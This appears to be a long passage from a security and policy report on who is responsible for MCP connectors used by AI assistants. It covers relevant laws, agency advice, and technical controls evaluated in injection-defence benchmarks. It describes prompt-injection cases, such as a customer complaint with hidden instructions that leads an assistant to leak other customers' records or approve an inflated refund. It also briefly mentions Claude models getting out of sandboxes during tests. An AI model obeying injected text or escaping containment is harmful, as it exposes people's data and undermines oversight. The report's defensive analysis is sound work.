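
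A stolen handle is a valid credential, as Kale calls it, only if the connector accepts it from anyone. A connector with sign-in can check that the handle belongs to the user whose access token came with the request. Session IDs needed much the same check, which the official Python kit once lacked. The maintainers could fix that for everyone who installed the new version. But when developers design their own handles, each of them has to get the check right, so Kale is correct on this point.

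Other parts of the revision fit the claim less well. The stricter sign-in rules give makers of assistants more to check. A company's gateway can now read the requested tool's name more easily, which helps enforcement on the network. Kale's own table of duties assigns the inspection of each request to the gateway. Hosts must also contain any malicious script in the interactive pages that connectors can now send them to display.

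The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) likewise said the revision changes "what the protocol is responsible for", but software has always had to enforce the protocol's rules. The revision moves some work from the shared kits to individual connector developers and some to host makers, and it gives customers who run a gateway a better tool.

### Shared responsibility, and what falls outside it

Cloud companies publish a shared responsibility model, which lists what the provider secures and what the customer secures. Amazon Web Services secures its buildings, hardware and underlying software, while customers secure their data, accounts and settings. The provider's share grows if the customer buys a finished application instead of a bare server. Microsoft has a version for AI that separates the platform running the model, the application around it, and the way people use it.

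Connector makers publish narrower statements about their own products.

| Maker's product | What the maker takes on | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| MCP specification and official kits | Flaws in the rules and kits, such as sign-in bypasses and leaked tokens | Isolating local connectors |
| MCP reference connectors | Examples from which developers can learn | Making a connector fit for real use |
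| LiteLLM gateway | Fixes, with rewards for reports of supply-chain flaws and of access without a sign-in | Installing updates, choosing administrators |
| HashiCorp's connector for Vault, its store for secrets | The connector's own security model | The AI model, its training data and its built-in weaknesses |

Customers can easily misread how responsibility is divided, as the reference connectors show. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes these connectors as educational examples, not production-ready products, and offers no bug bounty for flaws in them. But Anthropic maintains them as part of the MCP project, which a company might reasonably take as a sign of quality.

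Each of these limits is fairly reasonable by itself. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the AI model because HashiCorp doesn't make or choose it. The document also warns that one connector can override another's tools, which HashiCorp can't prevent from inside its own connector. But a hostile complaint can do harm even when the kit and both connectors work as their makers promised, and the customer then bears the loss, mostly because no one else has accepted it. In the usual cloud arrangement, by contrast, the customer is responsible largely for settings it can change.

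The maker's share of the responsibility can also be larger than its customers realise. Drift's customers couldn't have protected Salesloft's GitHub account, where that break-in began. A useful list of duties would therefore cover the maker's storage and monitoring as well as the customer's settings.

### Directories that publish without checking

When a developer installs a connector written by an unknown programmer, the directory that lists it is often the only company between them. bdtechtalks reports that when OX submitted a test entry to 11 directories, nine of them, including LobeHub and Cursor Directory, published it without any security review. GitHub rejected it, and Cline did not respond.

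OX Security submitted a harmless entry to each directory, so the test shows that a harmful command could get in, but not how often that happens. GitHub rejected the entry, though it might not catch a better-disguised command. OX advises companies to install connectors only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. That seems sensible given the results, since a listing in the other directories may mean only that somebody submitted the connector.

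In its fourth proposal to Anthropic, OX said directories should require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity the directory had verified. A customer would then know who published the connector and whom to contact about a flaw. The signed manifest wouldn't show that the code was safe, and the developer could still change a remote connector after the directory approved it.

### What 272 experts think

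The largest survey on who should deal with AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. It questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The survey used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, see the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

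The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls this a "responsibility gap". Saeri and colleagues describe the mismatch as a form of moral hazard, in which the people who suffer from a failure are not the ones best able to prevent it. Banks had a similarly weak incentive to prevent cash-machine fraud when they could make their customers pay for it.

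Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. The method can remove disagreements caused by misunderstandings, but experts who agree can still be wrong. Their answers also cover risks as varied as weapons, unemployment and false information, so the overall result is weak evidence about connectors.

The survey's definition of responsibility is more useful here. It combines who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. In the LiteLLM case, each criterion applies to a different party. The kit's maintainers could have added a warning, LiteLLM should have restricted who could enter commands, and a customer who didn't install the fix left the system open to attack.

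Later summaries have blurred who the experts meant by "developers". NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on another company's summary, writes that the survey gives developers primary responsibility for AI security risk "with full consensus". It then discusses the people who build agents and define their tools, but the experts' highest ratings went to developers of general-purpose AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In its reply to OX, Anthropic used "developers" to mean the people who build applications on the MCP kits, so the survey does not support leaving the checks to them.

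## What do laws and official guidance require, and of whom?

Connectors fall under rules that lawmakers wrote for other things, such as personal data, software products and banks' suppliers. Most of these rules place duties on an organisation as a whole and let it decide which team carries them out. To see what they require in the running example, suppose the customer-service company is in Spain, where EU law applies.

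### Who is responsible for the customer records?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The company is the controller of its customers' complaints, even when an AI agent reads them.

Spain's data protection agency, in AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, recommends starting as if no AI were involved. For example, a company could have an office assistant book a business trip, hire a travel agency or use an agent. The data and the outside services may be the same in all three cases, and then so is most of the legal analysis. After that, the company has to look at what each service receives:

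- A service that supplies only general information, such as opening hours, and can't link the request to a person has no role under the GDPR.
- A service that receives personal data in order to do part of the company's work is a processor.
- An organisation that receives the data for its own purposes is a separate controller, such as an insurer to which a clinic sends details of a patient's treatment.

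Applied to the example, this gives roughly the following roles.

| Party | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Controller | Nothing in the choice of software |
| Assistant vendor | Processor | Training its own models on the complaints |
| Author of the database connector | None, since the code runs on the company's computers | A version that sends data back to the author |
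| Operator of the email connector | Processor | Using the messages for its own purposes |
| Database and mail providers | Processors | Using the data for their own purposes |
| Employee | None separately, while working for the company | Using the records for private ends |

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why it uses the data becomes a controller for that use. The email connector's operator could therefore be a processor when it sends a reply and a controller when it analyses the same reply to improve its product.

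### Where the roles are disputed

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is less confident that the roles are easy to assign. Its report *Tech futures agentic AI* lists the division between controllers and processors among the new risks from agents. Dividing these roles gets harder when several companies supply parts of one system, according to *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations* by the trade body techUK. The ICO's report sets out early thinking and is explicitly not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes.

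A travel agency can be a processor or a controller, depending on whose purposes it serves. AEPD treats an agency that a company hires to arrange staff travel as a processor. In an example from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national regulators together, an agency that books flights and hotels for its own customers is a controller, and so are the airline and the hotel. A connector's operator can easily do both kinds of work on the same day.

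It can also be unclear whose processor the operator is, since a connector included in the assistant and one picked from a directory could look identical on the employee's screen. If the assistant vendor includes the email connector in its own service, the operator is the vendor's sub-processor. The vendor then needs the company's permission to use the operator, and is fully liable to the company if the operator fails in its data protection duties. If the employee picked the connector from a directory, the operator probably works directly for the company, and the vendor may have no obligations to the company for it.

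The AEPD expects the controller to settle this in advance by documenting the data flows and recording every third party and its role, which it can do only for connectors it knows about.

### What the GDPR then demands

Article 28 requires a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and to have a contract with each of them. Among other things, the processor must follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, get authorisation before using sub-processors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

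The employee connected the mailbox with one click, so whether there was a valid contract depends on the operator's standard terms and on whether the employee had the authority to accept them for the company. The terms may well contain the required clauses, but nobody at the company assessed the operator's guarantees, so the company has probably broken Article 28 even if no data leaks.

AEPD uses the term "Build Your Own Agentic" for a related problem, in which staff assemble agents outside company policy because the tools make it easy. It says that when a company introduces an agent, at least the managers responsible for the business function, IT and quality should take part, along with the data protection officer where appropriate. This list is unusually specific for official guidance, but it leaves out the security team and doesn't put any of these managers in charge.

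The GDPR makes it difficult for a company's data protection officer to be the owner of its connectors. The officer has to monitor the company's use of data independently, and can't do so while also deciding how the company uses it.

Under Article 32 of the GDPR, controllers and processors must both take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The article doesn't mention API keys, but a permanent administrator key on every staff computer would be hard to defend when a read-only key was available. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. However, the controller has to prove that they were adequate, which would be hard for a company with no record of its connectors.

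Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. The controller must then notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. Under the current rule, if a thief copies the mailbox token on a Thursday, and the operator notices on Monday and tells the company at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the company has until about 10 a.m. on Friday to notify the regulator.

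The operator's only contact at the company may be the employee who clicked "approve". If that employee leaves the warning unread for a week, the regulator could reasonably ask why the company had no better way to receive it.

In the hostile complaint example described earlier, the assistant's disclosure of customers' records to a stranger would also count as a breach, even with no stolen credential or faulty connector. Under Article 82, a processor has to pay for damage only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. The customers' claims would therefore fall mainly on the company.

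### Makers must report attacks on their products

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must report severe security incidents on the same schedule, except that the final report is due within a month (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

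Makers file these reports through a single EU platform, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). They must also inform affected users, which is probably more useful to someone who needs to switch off a connector.

The CRA's reporting rules cover products that were already on the market, and they still apply after a maker ends support. A maker has to report an attack only once it knows about it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that nobody has to search old products for exploited flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news report can be enough to start the reporting period.

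According to the law firm Freshfields, a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. OX Security's harmless tests would therefore not count. The attacks on the LiteLLM gateway in June 2026 would have counted if they had come three months later. The gateway's maker would then have had 24 hours to send the first warning, if it supplies the gateway commercially in the EU.

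### Most of the example's connectors fall outside

The database connector's developer published it for free and makes no money from it. The Act doesn't treat this as a commercial activity, so the developer has no duties under it. That could change if the developer sold a paid version. If the assistant vendor built the connector into its commercial application, the vendor would have to report exploited flaws in it, because they would then be flaws in the vendor's product.

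The Act creates a category between hobbyists and commercial makers called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation, or the Agentic AI Foundation under it, could well be the steward of the official MCP kits. A steward has to maintain a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop, but the authorities can't fine it.

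TechTarget includes stewards among those who had to start reporting in September 2026. That is doubtful, because stewards' duties are in Article 24, and the Act brought forward only Article 14, on makers' reports, and some rules on testing bodies. On a literal reading, stewards have until December 2027. Ireland's cyber agency, the NCSC, goes further on its page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* and tells "all entities" to report, which would wrongly include companies that only use a product.

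The email connector probably falls outside the Act too, for a different reason. A connector that an unrelated firm offers purely as an online service isn't normally a product under the Act. The Act covers an online service when it is part of a product, such as the server that a maker's own application needs to work. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, sets security rules for cloud services but mostly exempts small providers.

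So the Act may bind the assistant vendor without covering either connector its assistant uses. Its strongest effect on connectors is likely to be indirect, through vendors that are responsible for the open-source code they ship. From December 2027, these vendors must also exercise due diligence when choosing such components.

### The AI Act and high-risk uses

The EU AI Act's main duties for users of AI, whom it calls deployers, apply to those with high-risk systems. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, but not normally drafting replies to complaints. If the company used the same assistant and database connector to rank job applicants, it would have to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

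That last duty comes close to ownership in the full sense, because the overseers must have authority as well as a task. But they oversee how the AI system is used, and they may not control the credentials of a connector the system relies on.

Article 25(4) deals with connectors more directly. It requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools or services for it, covering the information and technical access the maker needs. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the database connector's author would again have no duty.

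The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. It also proposed softening a broader duty, in force since February 2025, for deployers to make sure their staff understand AI well enough to use it.

### Financial firms have to name someone

The rules are stricter if the company in the example is a bank or an insurer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes a financial firm fully responsible for the technology services it buys. The firm must keep a register of its contracts for these services, and the contracts must cover matters such as data protection, help during incidents and the right to terminate. Contracts for services that support critical functions must also provide for inspections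 and an exit plan.

Under DORA, the management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk. Article 5(3) also requires all but the smallest firms to either create a role to monitor their technology suppliers or make a member of senior management responsible for overseeing the risk from them. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a connector owner, and it would cover the email connector's supplier. It fits the database connector poorly because that connector has no supplier and no contract to register. DORA separately requires an inventory of the firm's own technology, which should include the database connector if someone reports it.

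In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires financial firms to give named individuals responsibility for particular areas. Regulators can penalise a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. At larger firms, the person who holds the chief operations function is normally responsible for technology.

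Australia's Financial Accountability Regime works similarly. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) runs it jointly with the markets regulator, and it has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. APRA's security standard, CPS 234, also requires firms to define who is responsible for security decisions, approvals, oversight and operations. This resembles SC Media's recommendation to divide ownership by decision.

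Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that the UK regime and APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. That fairly summarizes the effect, but neither regime has a separate AI role. A firm names an executive for technology or for a line of business, and that person becomes accountable for the agents in that area. The executive may be several levels above anyone who has heard of the database connector, so the firm still has to link responsibility for the connector to that executive.

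### NIST is still asking questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance that companies in many countries follow voluntarily. Its work on agents is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how existing sign-in standards, including OAuth and MCP's use of it, could apply to agents inside organisations. The paper is a draft that consists largely of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to link that action to the human who authorised it.

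The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still has the status "Soliciting Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The planned result is a voluntary practice guide with worked examples. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found that respondents to a separate NIST inquiry wanted the government to offer implementation guidance.

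NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that sharing credentials with agents creates accountability gaps, and that each agent needs its own identity, tied to the user or system operating it. Accountability here means being able to prove who did something, so a company could follow this advice completely and still have connectors that no one owns.

### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility clearly when an agent causes harm. They give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators. They also want organisations to include only components "that the owner fully understands and accepts the risks of", but don't say who that owner is or which department should appoint one.

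The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads customer records and can send email arguably goes beyond that. The advice isn't binding, and many companies clearly don't follow it, but they may find it harder to convince a regulator that their security measures were appropriate.

One of the partners, the US National Security Agency, published separate advice on connectors in May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends that an organisation keep an inventory of all its MCP agents and tools, with their versions and known security problems, and set up a formal process for tracking new vulnerabilities. It also warns that developers have stopped maintaining many popular servers.

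The NSA addresses most of this to "organizations". The main exception is scanning the network for insecure or unauthorised MCP servers, which it assigns to security teams. That is sensible, since a scan can find servers that no other team has reported. However, the database connector in the example is local, so a network scan would probably miss it. The NSA also doesn't say who should have the power to remove an unauthorised server.

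Parts of the NSA's advice are already outdated. The agency worked from the November 2025 version of MCP and criticised its session handling, which the July 2026 revision removed. The agency's recommendation to keep an inventory applies to any version.

### Which duties reach a connector?

In this table, the user is the organisation that uses the connector, and the author is someone who only publishes the code.

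| Duty | Who has it | Author | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28: vet processors and have a contract with them | Controller; processor for its sub-processors | No | Yes, if it handles personal data | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 32: appropriate security | Controller and processor | No | Yes, if it handles personal data | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 33: report breaches | Processor to controller; controller to regulator | No | Yes, to the user | Yes, to the regulator |
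| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited flaws | Maker of a commercial product | Only if the connector is commercial | Usually not, if it is purely an online service | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act: steward's duties, probably from December 2027 | Organisation that supports open-source software | Not an individual | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 26: human oversight and logs | Deployer of a high-risk system | No | No | Only for high-risk uses |
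| AI Act, Article 25(4): written agreement on tools | Maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers | Exempt if open source | Yes, if it supplies such a system | No |
| DORA: supplier register, contracts and a responsible role | EU financial firm | No | Through its contract | Yes, if a financial firm |
| UK and Australian accountability regimes | Financial firm and its named executives | No | No | Yes, if a financial firm |
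| NIST, NSA and joint agency advice | Nobody is legally bound | Advice | Advice | Advice |

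## Which technical controls reduce the risk?

The GDPR requires appropriate security and gives examples such as encryption, but it doesn't prescribe a fixed set of controls, so the customer-service company has to choose its own. Some controls are meant to keep harmful text and code away from the assistant, while others limit what the assistant can do once an attack has succeeded. These limits are generally more dependable because they work even if nobody recognises the attack, but they tend to block more legitimate work.

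### Approved lists and pinned versions

A company can keep a list of approved connectors and set the assistant to refuse all others. For a local connector, the list can also pin an exact version, so the computer no longer downloads the author's latest release by default. *MCP Security Best Practices*, a guide for people who build and run connectors, recommends comparing the tool descriptions each time a connector changes.

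Pinning the version would have protected users of postmark-mcp from the update that copied their email to an attacker, if someone had read the new code before approving it. An approved list also prevents mix-ups between packages with similar names. Neither measure helps against a complaint that contains hostile instructions, because it arrives through an approved connector. A company can't pin a remote connector, because the operator can change the code on its own server at any time.

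The main drawback of these controls is that they need continuing work. A pinned connector gets no security fixes until someone approves them, and attackers exploited one flaw in the LiteLLM gateway within 36 hours of the flaw's publication. Many companies don't keep up with this work. Cequence (2026), which sells protection for AI agents, and the research firm EMA surveyed IT and security leaders. At 14% of organisations, agents could connect to outside tools through MCP without restriction. Most of the others had an approved list, but only 49% of the organisations with a list had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it.

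### Narrow, short-lived tokens

If the assistant's database token only allows it to read the complaints of the customer whose case is open, the hostile complaint can't expose anyone else's records. Even if the model follows the instructions in it, the database won't return those records. Giving the token a short lifetime adds protection, mainly against slow leaks.

The server has to enforce limits on which tools can be used. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that a server might hide a tool from some users but still run it if they call it. Leaving "send mail" off the assistant's tool list therefore doesn't prevent its use unless the server also rejects the call.

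Permissions are hard to set accurately for each task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used 600 invented office requests, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them to predict the permissions and tested it on the other 100. Fixed limits for each department reduced exposure by 27.9% compared with granting every permission, with dangerous permissions counting for more. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%.

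However, the model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistakes as risk removed. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld one in only 11% of tasks, but granted unnecessary permissions more often. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary. No setting of either model met both conditions. An attacker who can influence the task description may also get the model to grant too many permissions, so the description should come from the employee's request, not the complaint.

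How narrow a scope can be also depends on the permissions the outside service offers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, there was no single smallest permission, because two or more grants would do the job and each allowed something the others didn't. The same was true of 3.2% of Google tasks. For example, to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data store, a company can grant access to 286 functions, some of which change data, or read-only access to 565 functions. The better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about damage to its data or leaks.

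Six AI models that chose among permission grants picked a minimal one in 99.0% of decisions. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the one chosen on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates for real agents may differ.

These tables cover which functions a token can call, but the hostile complaint depends on whose records the assistant requests and where it sends them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to cover these details as well as the choice of tool. If the customer database can't issue a token for one customer, the company could have the connector add the customer's number to every query, so that the model can't change it.

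The Model Context Protocol guidance advises connectors to start with a minimal scope and request more when a task needs it. Every further request interrupts the user, so the guidance also recommends requesting related scopes together, though this makes each request broader. Many companies don't limit access this way. In the Cequence survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with the least access necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of ordinary automation in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had excessive permissions.

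### Credential brokers and sandboxes

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the keys. The agent or connector sends it a request without a key, and the broker checks who sent it, adds the key, calls the service and returns the result. Someone who steals a settings file or chat log therefore doesn't get the keys.

The scripts from Trend Micro and Astrix protect the key less well, because they pass it to the connector. Keys in the agent's own environment variables are even more exposed. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper that compares agents with operating systems, found that every tool, sub-agent and MCP server the agent starts inherits those keys.

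A broker keeps the key secret but doesn't prevent misuse of the access that the key gives. If the hostile complaint causes the model to request every customer's records, the broker will add the key to that request unless it checks what the request is for. The company's broker also can't protect the mailbox token that the email connector's outside operator holds. Using a broker adds another service that has to work for every call. The case for brokers rests more on how they work than on measurements. However, GitGuardian found that a working secret typically appeared in about eight places on a machine, which suggests that reducing the number of copies would help.

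A sandbox restricts a local connector to certain files, network addresses and system functions. In the example, the database connector needs to reach the database and very little else. In a sandbox, the document converter could no longer read the settings file, and a command hidden in a stranger's project could damage only what was inside the sandbox. The MCP guidance says hosts "should" sandbox local connectors but does not require it.

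Someone has to work out what each connector needs, and *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a free program that helps. It searches a connector's code and tool descriptions for powerful abilities, such as running commands or writing files, and suggests limits. If the limits are too tight, the connector stops working. Limits that are too loose, or a sandbox that is set up incorrectly, can leave people believing they are protected when they aren't, as happened in the tests during which Claude models got into three companies' systems. A sandbox also can't stop harm done through access it permits, such as when an email connector adds a hidden recipient.

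### Sign-in through the company's identity provider

Normally each employee connects each connector and approves a consent page. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant with the company login.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider for access to the email connector. The provider checks the company's policy, such as which staff groups may use it, and returns a signed statement.
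3. The assistant passes the statement to the connector's sign-in server, which verifies it and issues an access token.

The employee never has to decide whether to approve a consent page, and administrators can see and withdraw access in one place. Administrators can also require a connector to accept only this kind of sign-in, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. This keeps employees from linking a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

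The exchange covers only the token between the assistant and the connector. An email connector run by an outside firm still needs its own token for the mailbox, and an intruder at that firm could steal that token, as happened at Salesloft. The extension wouldn't have prevented the Vercel breach either, because the employee had connected Context.ai directly to a Google account. The identity provider decides who may connect and with what scope, but doesn't check individual calls afterwards (InfoQ, 2026).

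At launch, Okta was the only identity provider that supported the extension, and only seven services, including Asana and Figma, had connectors that worked with it. Atlassian described its support as a private beta. Most of the published evidence is praise from customers for the easier set-up, which does little to show whether breaches become rarer.

A company can also give each agent its own identity, so that the logs show whether the agent or the employee acted. It can then shut off one agent without locking out an employee or breaking other programs, as disabling a shared account could. This doesn't stop an attack by itself, but it makes the response faster. Gravitee, which sells agent management, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK for *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) and found that only 17% of organisations gave each agent its own identity. Companies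 also need to remove the extra accounts when agents are no longer used. According to Cequence, 31% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and many left working credentials behind.

### Gateways

A gateway receives each tool call from the host, checks it against the company's rules, records it and passes it on. In the example, it could refuse any email to an address that isn't in the customer's file. It can also act as the credential broker.

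*NetInjectBench* (2026) compared such rules with instructions to the model, using agents that manage computer networks. With a safety prompt alone, the agents took unsafe actions in 13% of weak attacks and 38% of strong ones. A fixed list of permitted tools reduced both rates to 5%, mainly by blocking the most dangerous tool for everyone, including people with a good reason to use it. A gate that required proof of authorisation allowed no unsafe actions, but none of the attacks included that proof, so the test didn't show what would happen if an attacker forged or obtained it.

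A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. A local connector normally exchanges messages directly with the host, so the company has to reroute them through the gateway. The email connector sends its requests to the mail provider from the operator's computers, so those requests don't pass through the company's gateway. Posta, Pathan and Kobler also say in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that control gets harder when a connector belongs to another organisation.

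A gateway that stores credentials is also worth attacking. Attackers have exploited flaws in LiteLLM, and the thefts from OpenCode Console and Respan involved keys that customers had stored with a central service. The gateway's logs need protection too, since they may contain the complaints themselves.

### Tests of defences against injected text

Researchers have also built defences specifically against injected text, and some of these defences could run in a gateway. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested seven defences with five AI models on 90 office, software and marketplace tasks. Each combination of model and defence faced 1,433 attacks. These attacks tried to corrupt the task the agent was already doing, whereas the attacks in most earlier tests tried to give it a new one. In one case, a buyer's message supported a refund of $1,074.99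 when the order record allowed only $899.99.

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolation only | Removes suspicious instructions from tool results | 6.6% | 98.0% |
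| DRIFT, full version | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or apparently normal content supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Checks calls against rules that a model writes | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from and requires important ones to come from trusted sources | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but it also made the assistant fail at most ordinary tasks. Suppose the company handles 100,000 complaints, 100 of them hostile, and these rates apply. With DRIFT's isolation, about seven attacks would succeed and the assistant would fail at about 2,000 ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, one attack would succeed and about 86,700 tasks would fail. Choosing CaMeL would therefore prevent about six more attacks but leave the company with about 85,000 more tasks to do by hand. Zhang and colleagues wrote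 CaMeL's rules for this test, and looser rules might let more tasks succeed, but also more attacks.

Rules about which tools an agent may use did poorly because the attacks used permitted tools and got the agent to enter the wrong details. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked only 11 of 173 harmful calls. DRIFT's isolation reduced the success rate of attacks that stated a new goal to 2.4%, but attacks that made a false claim still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A false claim, such as a customer writing that the company has already agreed to a refund, doesn't look like an attack.

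All five models are now fairly old, and newer ones may need less help. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra with 43 attacks and 52 ordinary tasks. Without any defence, only one attack succeeded. Having a second AI model review each call didn't improve security, and the agent failed to complete six of the ordinary tasks. A filter that limited the agent to the tools each request needed stopped the one successful attack, but a single attack is too few to show that the filter works.

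Even without an added defence, resisting attacks can also keep a model from completing its tasks. In *INFUSE* (2026), another set of tests, attacks compromised 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, compared with an average of 19.6% across models. But the model completed 52.6% of its tasks when under attack, down from 75.0%.

Figures from different tests are hard to compare because the scoring method can greatly change the results. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attacks. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool that the attacker wanted counted as a success, but the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 1.2% of the runs. Tests can also understate the risk if the attacks are too easy. Shaw cites research in which attackers who adapted to eight defences succeeded more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some of their attacks to avoid a separate detector, but not to beat the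 defences themselves, so a determined attacker might do better than their table suggests.

### Human approval

A person can catch a harmful action that every automatic check has allowed, if approval requests are clear and rare. Suppose 200 employees each trigger 40 tool calls a day, and checking each call takes ten seconds. Checking all 8,000 would take about 22 hours of staff time a day. If the host asked only about emails to new addresses, and these made up 1% of the calls, the checks would take about 13 minutes a day.

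Huang and colleagues call the habit of accepting requests without reading them "approval fatigue". They assume users do this and didn't measure it, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. In OpenAI's tests, the confirmation policy barely changed how often GPT-6 Astra leaked data, so the host or gateway, not the model, should decide when to ask for approval.

Approval works best when the employee can compare the action with a reliable record. An approval prompt that shows only "Refund $1,074.99?" looks normal. If it also shows the $899.99 from the order record, the employee has a reason to refuse.

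### Rapid revocation

When something goes wrong, the company has to cut off access quickly. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of organisations had needed to revoke an agent's access during an incident, but only 6% could do so within an hour. Cequence found that 32% could automatically detect and contain an unwanted agent action within minutes. The two results are hard to reconcile, because Cequence asked about the harder task but found a higher success rate. Both surveys rely on what leaders believe about their organisations, and a timed drill would be better evidence. In the Trellix survey that Pogorelec reported, companies took about seven hours to detect an incident involving insiders and another eight to respond. Most of those companies count AI agents as insiders.

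Even a team that has practiced revoking keys may not act fast enough to prevent a theft. The attacker who used Drift's token copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Revocation mainly helps against attackers who return, and against keys that would otherwise work for years.

Managed sign-in speeds up the removal of access but may not make it instant. According to the Model Context Protocol page, revocation through the identity provider takes effect immediately. Anthropic says, more cautiously, that access "expires fast" if administrators choose short token lifetimes. Unless the connector checks with the identity provider on every call, a token already issued can keep working until it expires. If an administrator removes an employee's access at 10:05, a one-hour token issued at 10:00 could work until 11:00, but a ten-minute token would stop working at 10:10.

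### The hostile complaint, with controls in place

Suppose the company adopts all of these controls, and an attacker again submits a complaint with hidden instructions.

1. The employee opens the case. The broker obtains a ten-minute token that covers only this customer's complaints.
2. The database connector returns the complaint. A filter may remove the hidden paragraph, but suppose it misses it.
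3. The model requests other customers' records. The database refuses, because the token doesn't cover them, and the attack has failed.
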